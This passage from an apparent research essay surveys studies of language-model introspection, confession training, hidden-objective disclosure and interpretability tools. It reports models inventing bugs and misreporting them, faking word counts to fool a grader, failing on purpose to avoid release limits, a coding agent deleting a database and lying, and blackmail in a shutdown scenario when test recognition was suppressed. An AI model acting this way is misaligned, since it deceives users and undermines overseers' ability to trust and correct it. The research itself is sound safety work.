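Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma reaches its answer, using a tool that breaks a layer's activity into simpler recurring patterns called features. One group of features, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No" and is most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of other features respond to different kinds of injections. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others to surprised interjections. When these features activate, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "Yes".

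The researchers tested this account by changing the gates directly. Returning the leading gates to their normal level during an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into trials with no injection made the model report one up to 25.1 percent of the time. The gates therefore help cause the reports, but they can't be the whole mechanism.

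The leading gate hardly showed this pattern in the base model. Post-training seems to have developed it, rather than just making the model more willing to talk about what it could already detect.

### Denials that hide the ability

Many assistants learn to deny that they have thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit, which they regard as part of refusal training, was suppressing true reports. They found a refusal direction in Gemma by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removed it from the activations at each layer. At an injection strength of 2, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent.

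These figures could mean that refusal training left Gemma's ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart unchanged and only made the model much less willing to answer yes. Detecting 63.8 percent of injections with 7.3 percent false alarms gives a d′, the measure of sensitivity that Kou and colleagues applied to the word "wait", of about 1.8. A more cautious model with the same d′ that detected only 10.8 percent would produce a false alarm in about 0.1 percent of trials, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

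Removing a random direction of the same size had little or no benefit. Removing the refusal direction also improved four smaller or similar-sized models, though OLMo's gain was modest.

The researchers then tried to train away the denials. They gave five finished models about 1,000 preference pairs in which the better response affirmed having internal states, or something that plays a similar role, and the worse one denied it. True detections generally rose while false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional produced many false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect, so the content of the denials seems to matter more than the tone of the answers. Fine-tuning on the affirming responses alone often led models to report injections whether or not there had been any.

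Even smaller changes can bring out the ability. Macar and colleagues trained a list of numbers to add to one layer of Gemma, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They also cite Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who raised detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3 percent to nearly 40 percent by including accurate information about introspection in the prompt.

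Safety training that teaches models to refuse makes them less likely to report injections, and in some models it also prevents false reports. A developer who dropped this training might release a model that talked more about its internal states, but this would not be a sign of new self-monitoring. Similarly, a model that firmly denies having internal states may only have learned to give that answer.

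### Signs of self-monitoring in the workspace

Concept injection is an artificial test. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for information that a model could report in ordinary use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they introduce the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words that a model's current activations dispose it to use now or later. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the activations would carry through to the last layer, and averages the result over later positions in the text and 1,000 prompts:

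J = average of ∂h(last layer, now or later) / ∂h(this layer, now)

Applying J to the activations, followed by the model's usual final step, produces a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but as it wrote them the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness".

The researchers found that the model can report a small set of such representations, hold them in mind when told to, and use them in reasoning. This resembles the sharing of information that global workspace theory links to consciousness. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Developers therefore have a performance reason to train models that have such a workspace, whether or not anyone wants the models to introspect.

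Language models lack some features described by global workspace theory. They have no clearly separate input processors that compete to place information in the workspace, and they broadcast information in one pass through their layers, whereas the theory describes signals that loop back. Gurnee and colleagues are also unsure whether anything in the model matches "ignition", the sudden, competitive process by which information is thought to enter the workspace in the brain. A system can also share information widely without tracking how reliable it is, so a workspace alone does not provide self-monitoring.

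The comparison between base and post-trained models is more relevant to self-monitoring. After post-training, the workspace began to reflect the assistant's point of view, including concern about a user's safety while the model was still reading the message. It also contained apparent comments on the model's own conduct. The lens showed "fictional" when the model played another character, "but" when someone planted words that went against its preferences, and "damn" when it failed to follow an instruction to suppress a thought.

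The failed suppression is a real event inside the model. Lindsey had already found that Claude models told not to think about a word such as "aquariums" usually still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. A "damn" at that moment could mean some part of the model had detected the failure. But the lens finds words a model is disposed to say, and a model trained to play a conscientious assistant may just be disposed to say "damn" there. Comparing a base model with a finished one also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of other post-training stages.

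### The case against introspection

Researchers outside Anthropic tested Lindsey's result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts at least five groups that followed up within months. Many of their objections concern the yes-or-no question, because adding an arbitrary pattern to a model's activations might simply make it say yes more often.

Lindsey tested whether injecting concepts simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes by asking it unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found that it did not say yes more often. But Macar and colleagues recount that Godet found such a bias in Mistral-22B. Injection pushed its answers towards yes by a similar amount when it was asked about injected thoughts and when it was asked if 1 + 1 = 3. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without a yes-or-no answer, so the bias does not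 fully explain its ability to detect them.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter controls on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts and added related questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether another model had received an injection. When the injection was at any of many layers, the models answered yes to that question as often as they did when asked about an injection in themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of coherent trials, and said in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it made any of these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald believe that a real effect remains at the better settings.

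The models also often detected an injection without correctly identifying the concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their errors should have been related to it, so that an injection of "violin" might produce "music".

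Further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the concept. In one, putting the injected word in Qwen's earlier reply improved naming much more than detection. In another, the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began to answer. Detection stayed about the same, but Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection had been at a middle or late layer. Wrong names usually came about 12 words into the answer, while correct names came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen probably detected something unusual first, and the continuing injection then pushed it towards the right word.

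Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that models seem able to introspect. They compare the result with Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people invent explanations for mental processes they can't observe. On this view, "I notice something odd" can be a true report even if what follows is a guess.

Singh and colleagues also question the first part. In Lindsey's experiment, "somebody has changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model was tracking. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody changes its activations. Lindsey's result had replicated in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models often classified these prompts as injections. They still failed to tell manipulated prompts from injections when given a separate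 option for a manipulated prompt. Gemma3-27B, whose circuit Macar and colleagues had traced, failed in the same way.

This is strong evidence that the models don't specifically detect interference with their activations. It is weaker evidence that they detect nothing about themselves, because a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal state. A person can report a headache without knowing whether wine or a virus caused it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the source of a state differs from monitoring it. They argue that an ordinary response to an irregularity would produce the same reports, even if the model didn't represent the state as its own, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection.

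The circuit in Gemma makes the simplest version of this objection less likely. Macar and colleagues found that the size of the injected pattern did not explain detection. A single direction in the activations did not explain it either, since for some pairs of concepts Gemma detected both a pattern and its exact opposite. But the circuit could still be a more complicated alarm, because the features that suppress the gates may respond to anything out of place. Macar and colleagues themselves describe the process as anomaly detection.

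In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a different definition, under which a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. They asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. A model might infer a high temperature by reading its own erratic text, but another reader could make the same inference.

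The ability also seems not to extend to every state that affects behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting patterns associated with pain into a model. The patterns changed how the model behaved and could still be read from its activations where it formed its answer. The model could also be trained to name them without error. Without that training, however, it reported them more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. A system that monitored its internal states in general should have done better.

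In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors, including a learned habit of denying mental states, can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. The best candidates for real introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't test in this way. Shiller therefore thinks it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

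That demand is reasonable, especially since small details can change the results. For example, Gemma's record of no false alarms holds for trials numbered 1 to 10. Macar and colleagues found that calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made the model report an injected thought about apples.

### What is left to attribute

If Shiller's alternative explanations explain all the evidence, preference training taught models when to say no, and the models are not introspecting. In that case, neither safety research nor capability incentives produced introspection. Conclusions about other kinds of self-monitoring would not change.

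Even if Singh and colleagues are right that models respond to irregularities in general, that ability still needs explaining. A system that detects when its processing has gone off course is monitoring itself in a broad sense, though it may represent nothing about its own states. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injected concepts in training, so the mechanism must have developed for another purpose. Noticing that a word doesn't fit its context is useful for almost any task with text.

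A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* disputes the claim that predicting other people's text gives a model no reason to introspect, arguing that the internet is full of people introspecting. A model may well learn the language of introspection by predicting such passages. But the base models' many false alarms suggest that they learned to claim unusual thoughts without learning when the claims were true.

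Preference training, which came out of safety research, is the best-supported source of introspection so far. Fine-tuning on good examples, the likely substitute, did not produce the ability in OLMo, so safety researchers may have accidentally brought it about sooner. But reinforcement learning on correct answers also makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and Macar and colleagues did not test whether it could produce introspection in a model that had never had preference training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would be a good model to test. If it can detect injections, companies would have produced the ability without any method from safety research.

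Few people have a reason to deliberately train models to detect concepts injected into their activations. Customers have little use for this ability because they don't inject concepts into their models. Safety researchers might value a model that can report accurately on its internal states, but they also alter activations to study models, and a model that notices this may behave differently. Deliberate training is feasible. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect such alterations with up to 95.5 percent accuracy, although the training also weakened the models' refusals.

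Because introspection is an accidental by-product of preference training, it is harder to avoid than a planned feature would be. Removing the safety pairs from OLMo's preference data left most of the ability in place, so safety researchers could not prevent it just by withholding their own data. Developers would also have to give up preference training for code, science and conversation, which they have strong commercial reasons to keep.

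## Training models to report on their own conduct

OLMo's developer did not set out to teach the model to detect injected concepts, but other researchers have tried to train models to report on themselves. They want to know things that a model's answers may not reveal, such as whether it cheated on a task or whether it can suffer.

### Questions with known answers

People's reports of pain are some of the best evidence that they are in pain, but a language model may write "I am in pain" only because people in its training text did. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed making such reports more trustworthy by training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check. A model might have to estimate how accurately it answers questions on some topic, say whether it wrote a given passage, or name the part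 of a prompt that most influenced its answer. If it then answered new kinds of checkable questions correctly, researchers would have some reason to trust its answers about pain and desire, which they can't check.

A model could answer many of these questions from general knowledge about AI. Perez and Long would therefore train a control model on similar questions that need no introspection, such as questions about average accuracy on a mathematics exam instead of the model's own. If 30 percent of the introspection-trained model's answers report pain, compared with 10 percent of the control's, the ratio of 3 counts as introspective evidence that the model feels pain. A ratio below 1 would count as evidence against it.

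The training might also create the states that researchers hoped to detect. Perez and Long point out that on some theories, consciousness involves representing one's own internal states, so teaching a model to introspect could make it conscious. Their other example is a romantic chatbot. If its developer rewards it for truthfulness and its users reward it for saying that it has preferences, it can satisfy both only by having preferences. If a trained model denied having a state, that would still be some evidence that the original model lacked it too, since this kind of training could only have made the state more likely.

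Perez and Long suspected that ordinary training already encourages a little introspection, because web text now includes a lot of chatbot output, and a chatbot can predict a similar model's text partly by using what it would write itself. A blog post, *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, argues the opposite. When training text contains a question about inner states, the correct prediction is the original writer's answer, regardless of the state of the model being trained. A model could therefore learn not to introspect when asked, even if it is able to. The post gives the example that models can't say how many tokens a sentence contains, although they probably register the number. A commenter doubts that they do, because little in training requires an exact count, and adds that people are also unaware of the blind spot in their own vision.

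The post suggests that reinforcement learning may work against this effect, because a reasoning model that detects a gap in its knowledge can avoid making up an answer. The evidence for that is poor so far, since rewards for correct answers tend to teach models to guess. The argument about imitation has better support. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. Direct self-reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour, while the models' answers about a generic AI assistant had a correlation of 0.16. The models also understated their harmful conduct. They seem to have described AI assistants in general, and did that better when the question wasn't about them.

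### Predicting and explaining one's own choices

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), including Perez and Long, tried an early version of the kind of training those two had proposed. They asked models about answers the models would give, without letting them write the answers out. For example, a model that would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should say that the second letter of its answer would be "o". Training on 30,000 examples raised accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 percent for GPT-4o and from 26.4 to 48.5 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

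Binder and colleagues tested whether another model could predict Llama's behaviour equally well by studying its answers. They trained GPT-4o to do this with as many examples as Llama had. Llama predicted its own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. Both results suggest that the models used information about themselves that an observer lacked.

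That information may be quite limited. A model could work out the start of its answer internally and read off the second letter, a process Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. This would explain why the models failed when a prediction depended on a long answer, such as a story. The training also didn't improve performance on related tasks, including coordination with copies of the same model. Perez and Long's proposal depends on broad generalisation, which this experiment didn't produce.

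Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the reasons for their choices. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five features. If wᵢ is the weight on feature i and xᵢ is how much of that feature an option has, the decision-maker picks the option with the higher total

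w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

GPT-4o and a smaller version learned to imitate each decision-maker from 50 of its choices, without seeing the weights behind them. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they were weighing each feature. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for a copy without this training. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones.

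Further training on accurate reports about half of the decision-makers raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. It also helped with preferences that the researchers had not trained into the model, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for new decision-makers whose tastes GPT-4o had to imagine. The best result in people is about 0.8. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected or had simply learned to report each preference when they learned the preference itself. Most of the team worked at universities, so such a study doesn't require an AI company's safety department, though these researchers also hoped it would make AI safer.

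### A separate reward for confessing

A model's self-monitoring is of little use to an overseer unless the model reports the results honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward models for admitting misconduct. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

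One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", which could fool a careless grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The model could in principle fool the confession's grader as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be rewarded more. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In its confession, the model might also get away with a false denial half the time, but it can instead point to the line of code that contains the trick, which is easy to verify. If the grader accepts such evidence more than half the time, confessing has a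 higher expected reward than lying.

OpenAI trained a model using a weak grader for both its answers and its confessions, which are reports on its own conduct. As expected, the model learned to exploit the grader in its answers. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests that tried to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time on average. OpenAI appears to count this as a share of all trials, which gives a lower figure than counting only the trials where the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 40 percent of trials, for instance, it would have failed to confess in about one in nine of those.

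Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The training thus made the model more willing to report what it noticed, but there is little sign that it noticed more. This fits Barak and colleagues' later analysis, which found that after training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where models had a reason to fail on purpose because they were told that a score above 50 percent would prevent their release. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not doing so to stay under the limit.

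A model can confess accurately just by rereading its answer, but it also has access to the activations behind that answer, which another model would lack. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this access helps. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's. This would help test whether confession training produces self-monitoring in the strict sense.

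### Disclosing hidden objectives and habits

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used much simpler training in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each, one in which the model answered correctly and one in which it gave a false answer. In both conversations, the user then asked if the answer was true, and the model told the truth.

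In tests, the model was given long tasks with a hidden objective and told to keep it secret. One such objective was to book visitors' flights only on American Airlines, even though its tickets cost far more. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it when it had one and almost never did so otherwise, for an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false admissions) of 0.98. It revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, but was no less likely than the original to pursue the hidden objective.

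The training worked best when the model's admissions matched its beliefs. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, then trained one copy to label answers by the facts and another to label them by what the model believed. The first copy lost most of the honesty on other tasks, while the second kept much of it. This result fits the argument about imitation, because training on statements that don't depend on the model's own state can't teach it to consult that state.

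The secret objectives were in the text the model was reading, so the experiment tested candour rather than introspection. The trained model was also less likely to follow the developer's standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, doing so 61 percent of the time, down from 72. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, found that the method also makes models commit more factual errors on questions like those in training. In their experiments, mistakes the model hadn't produced itself made better training examples, whereas Li and colleagues had found them much less effective, so the best training method is still unsettled.

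A habit learned in training is harder for a model to report than a written instruction. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, such as downplaying fire risks or making errors only when correcting spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that, when attached to each copy, made it describe its habit. They also used preference training to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

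Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator identified the habit 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool. The test was fairly lenient because the investigator had ten guesses per model.

Size alone did not make models better at describing themselves. Qwen models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all described their implanted habits less than 10 percent of the time without an adapter trained for self-description. With an adapter, accuracy was 37.7 percent for the smallest model and 77.3 percent for the largest. Greater capability seems to give a model more to report, but these models needed deliberate training to report it.

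The adapter was less successful with a model that had learned dozens of habits, all aimed at getting high scores from the reward models used in training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the aim behind them. In the test where models failed on purpose, the reports also covered what the models did better than why they did it.

Models can also confess to things they haven't learned to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B, Shenoy and colleagues' main model, admitted to each of four AuditBench habits when asked 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, although it hadn't been trained to have them. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5 percent of the time. One of the habits was inventing citations, which many models do anyway, so some of the confessions may have been true.

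False confessions matter most when a dangerous habit is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have such a habit, and a model reports having it 60 percent of the time when it does and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. An auditor who asked each model once would expect 3 true confessions and 19 false ones.

### Counterfactual reflection training

A model that learns to describe its conduct honestly may also behave better. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with a method called counterfactual reflection training. The paper argues that a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say. If so, changing what the model would say about a situation should also change how it reasons in that situation.

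The researchers started with 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. They let Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each task, then cut the transcript short at a random turn. In some transcripts the model had already done something wrong, such as disabling part of a program to silence a failing test. In others it might have been about to misbehave, or was working normally.

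Where the researchers cut the transcript, they added a short message asking the model to reflect, such as a question about the most honest thing it could do now. To get a good reply, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then deleted the principles from the transcript and fine-tuned the model on the reflection alone. The training did not reward or correct anything the model had done in the task.

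Neither test prompted the model to reflect. In the first, the model was put in the position of an agent that had looked for a software bug, failed to find one and planted a fake. It then had to give a progress report, which a grader scored from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. In the second, the model was given a professional role with a deceptive instruction, such as overstating legal risks to increase a law firm's fees. The model scored 1 for following the instruction, 0 for refusing and telling the user about it, and 0.5 for doing neither.

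The researchers also checked whether the trained model relied on new representations. They found words such as "ethical" and "honestly" that had become more active in its workspace, removed the corresponding patterns from the activations, and repeated the tests.

| Test | Model | Score | Score after removing the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty about the planted bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
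| Dishonesty about the planted bug | After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deception in a professional role | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deception in a professional role | After reflection training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training cut dishonesty about the bug from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the patterns undid most of that reduction. Removing them from the original model didn't change its score, so the removal hadn't made models less honest in general. In the professional roles, training cut deception from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the patterns raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the original's by 0.10, which means much of the increase had nothing to do with the training. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the patterns.

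The words that became more active are mainly about values, so the model may have learned to keep honesty in mind without tracking its own conduct any more closely. The technique could be used for safety or capability. A product team with no interest in ethics could write reflections on whether the code handles unusual inputs, and might get more careful programming.

### Whether a company indifferent to safety would build this

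Customers have some reason to want self-reports. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* presents confessions to business readers as an answer to models that overstate their confidence or cover up shortcuts. OpenAI lists greater trust in a model's outputs among its aims.

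Trust is a weaker motive than these examples suggest, because a company can often earn it more easily in other ways. An ordinary log would have recorded the database deletion whether or not the agent was honest. Confessions are more useful for failures that no log would identify, such as the false word counts. But a company might hesitate to sell an assistant that lists its own faults after every answer. Businesses that build products on a model also need it to keep their instructions confidential, and training a model to disclose secret instructions may make it disclose these legitimate ones too.

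A team working on performance has a better reason to want confessions, because a model that cheats on its tests is learning the wrong thing. The team could safely use confessions to find and repair faulty tests. Penalising the model for each trick it confessed to would be more direct, but it would ruin the method, which depends on confessions never leading to a penalty.

Auditing is a more straightforward commercial use. Several companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a malicious customer can remove a model's safeguards with training data that is encrypted or looks harmless. Shenoy and colleagues made nine such models, and the adapter exposed seven of them at least once in five attempts. A company that sells fine-tuning would want to catch these customers even if it cared only about its reputation.

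Liability could give a company a reason to collect its models' confessions or to avoid them. Records of the confessions might show a court that the company looked for faults and corrected them, but they might also show that it knew about a fault and kept selling the product. A company that feared the second outcome more would prefer not to ask its models to confess.

The origins of these methods suggest that commercial demand alone had not been enough. Li and colleagues worked in a training programme for safety researchers, the adapters came from fellows at Anthropic, and OpenAI presents confessions as part of its approach to safety. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also cites 2025 work at Anthropic on getting models to be honest about themselves. Three groups reached similar ideas within a year, so probably no single group was essential, but all three were doing safety research. Without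 this research, companies might have turned to self-report later, as agents took on work that was harder to check, but nothing here suggests they were close to doing so.

### Reading a model from outside

Safety researchers have other tools, some of which reduce the need for self-report. The Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to use, can reveal misconduct without anyone questioning the model. In one test, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" before its text gave any hint of deception.

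A natural language autoencoder uses one network to describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards both networks for accurate reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues note that such tools can express ideas that a list of single words can't, but take much more compute to run and may describe things that aren't in the activations.

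Reading a model's internals may reveal motives that its self-reports miss. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model trained to please reward models. It had the same design as the model whose aim the adapter never revealed. The words "reward" and "bias" were active at the start of its replies, even to simple arithmetic questions, but were not active in a normal model. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, and an auditor who didn't might overlook two words among 25. On AuditBench, where the investigator didn't know the answer, the best tool that relied on a model's internals succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the adapter.

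Researchers can also keep self-report out of the model that customers use. *Split Personality Training* puts an honest reporter in an adapter that stays off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. Developers can make the reporter as suspicious or long-winded as they like without making the product worse. The main model also gains no new habit of reporting on itself, which is an advantage for anyone who worries about building conscious systems, though the combined system might still raise that concern whenever the adapter is on.

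### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators would prefer some models to be less able to recognize their own situation, because a model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. When the institute tested one model before its release, the model very often considered that it might be in an evaluation.

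Gurnee and colleagues measured how a model's recognition that it is being tested can hide bad behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 71 percent of runs, the model said in its reasoning that this was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. The researchers then removed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. After that, it mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

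A model can recognise a test with little introspection, for example by noticing an implausible email. Models will therefore recognise tests more often as their general reading skills improve, even if nobody wants this. Binder and colleagues warn that introspection could add to the problem, since a model might use the limits of its own knowledge to work out how people are testing or using it. When they trained models to predict their own behaviour, the models did not get better at tasks that involve self-awareness, but those models date from 2024 and had learned to predict only simple features of short answers.
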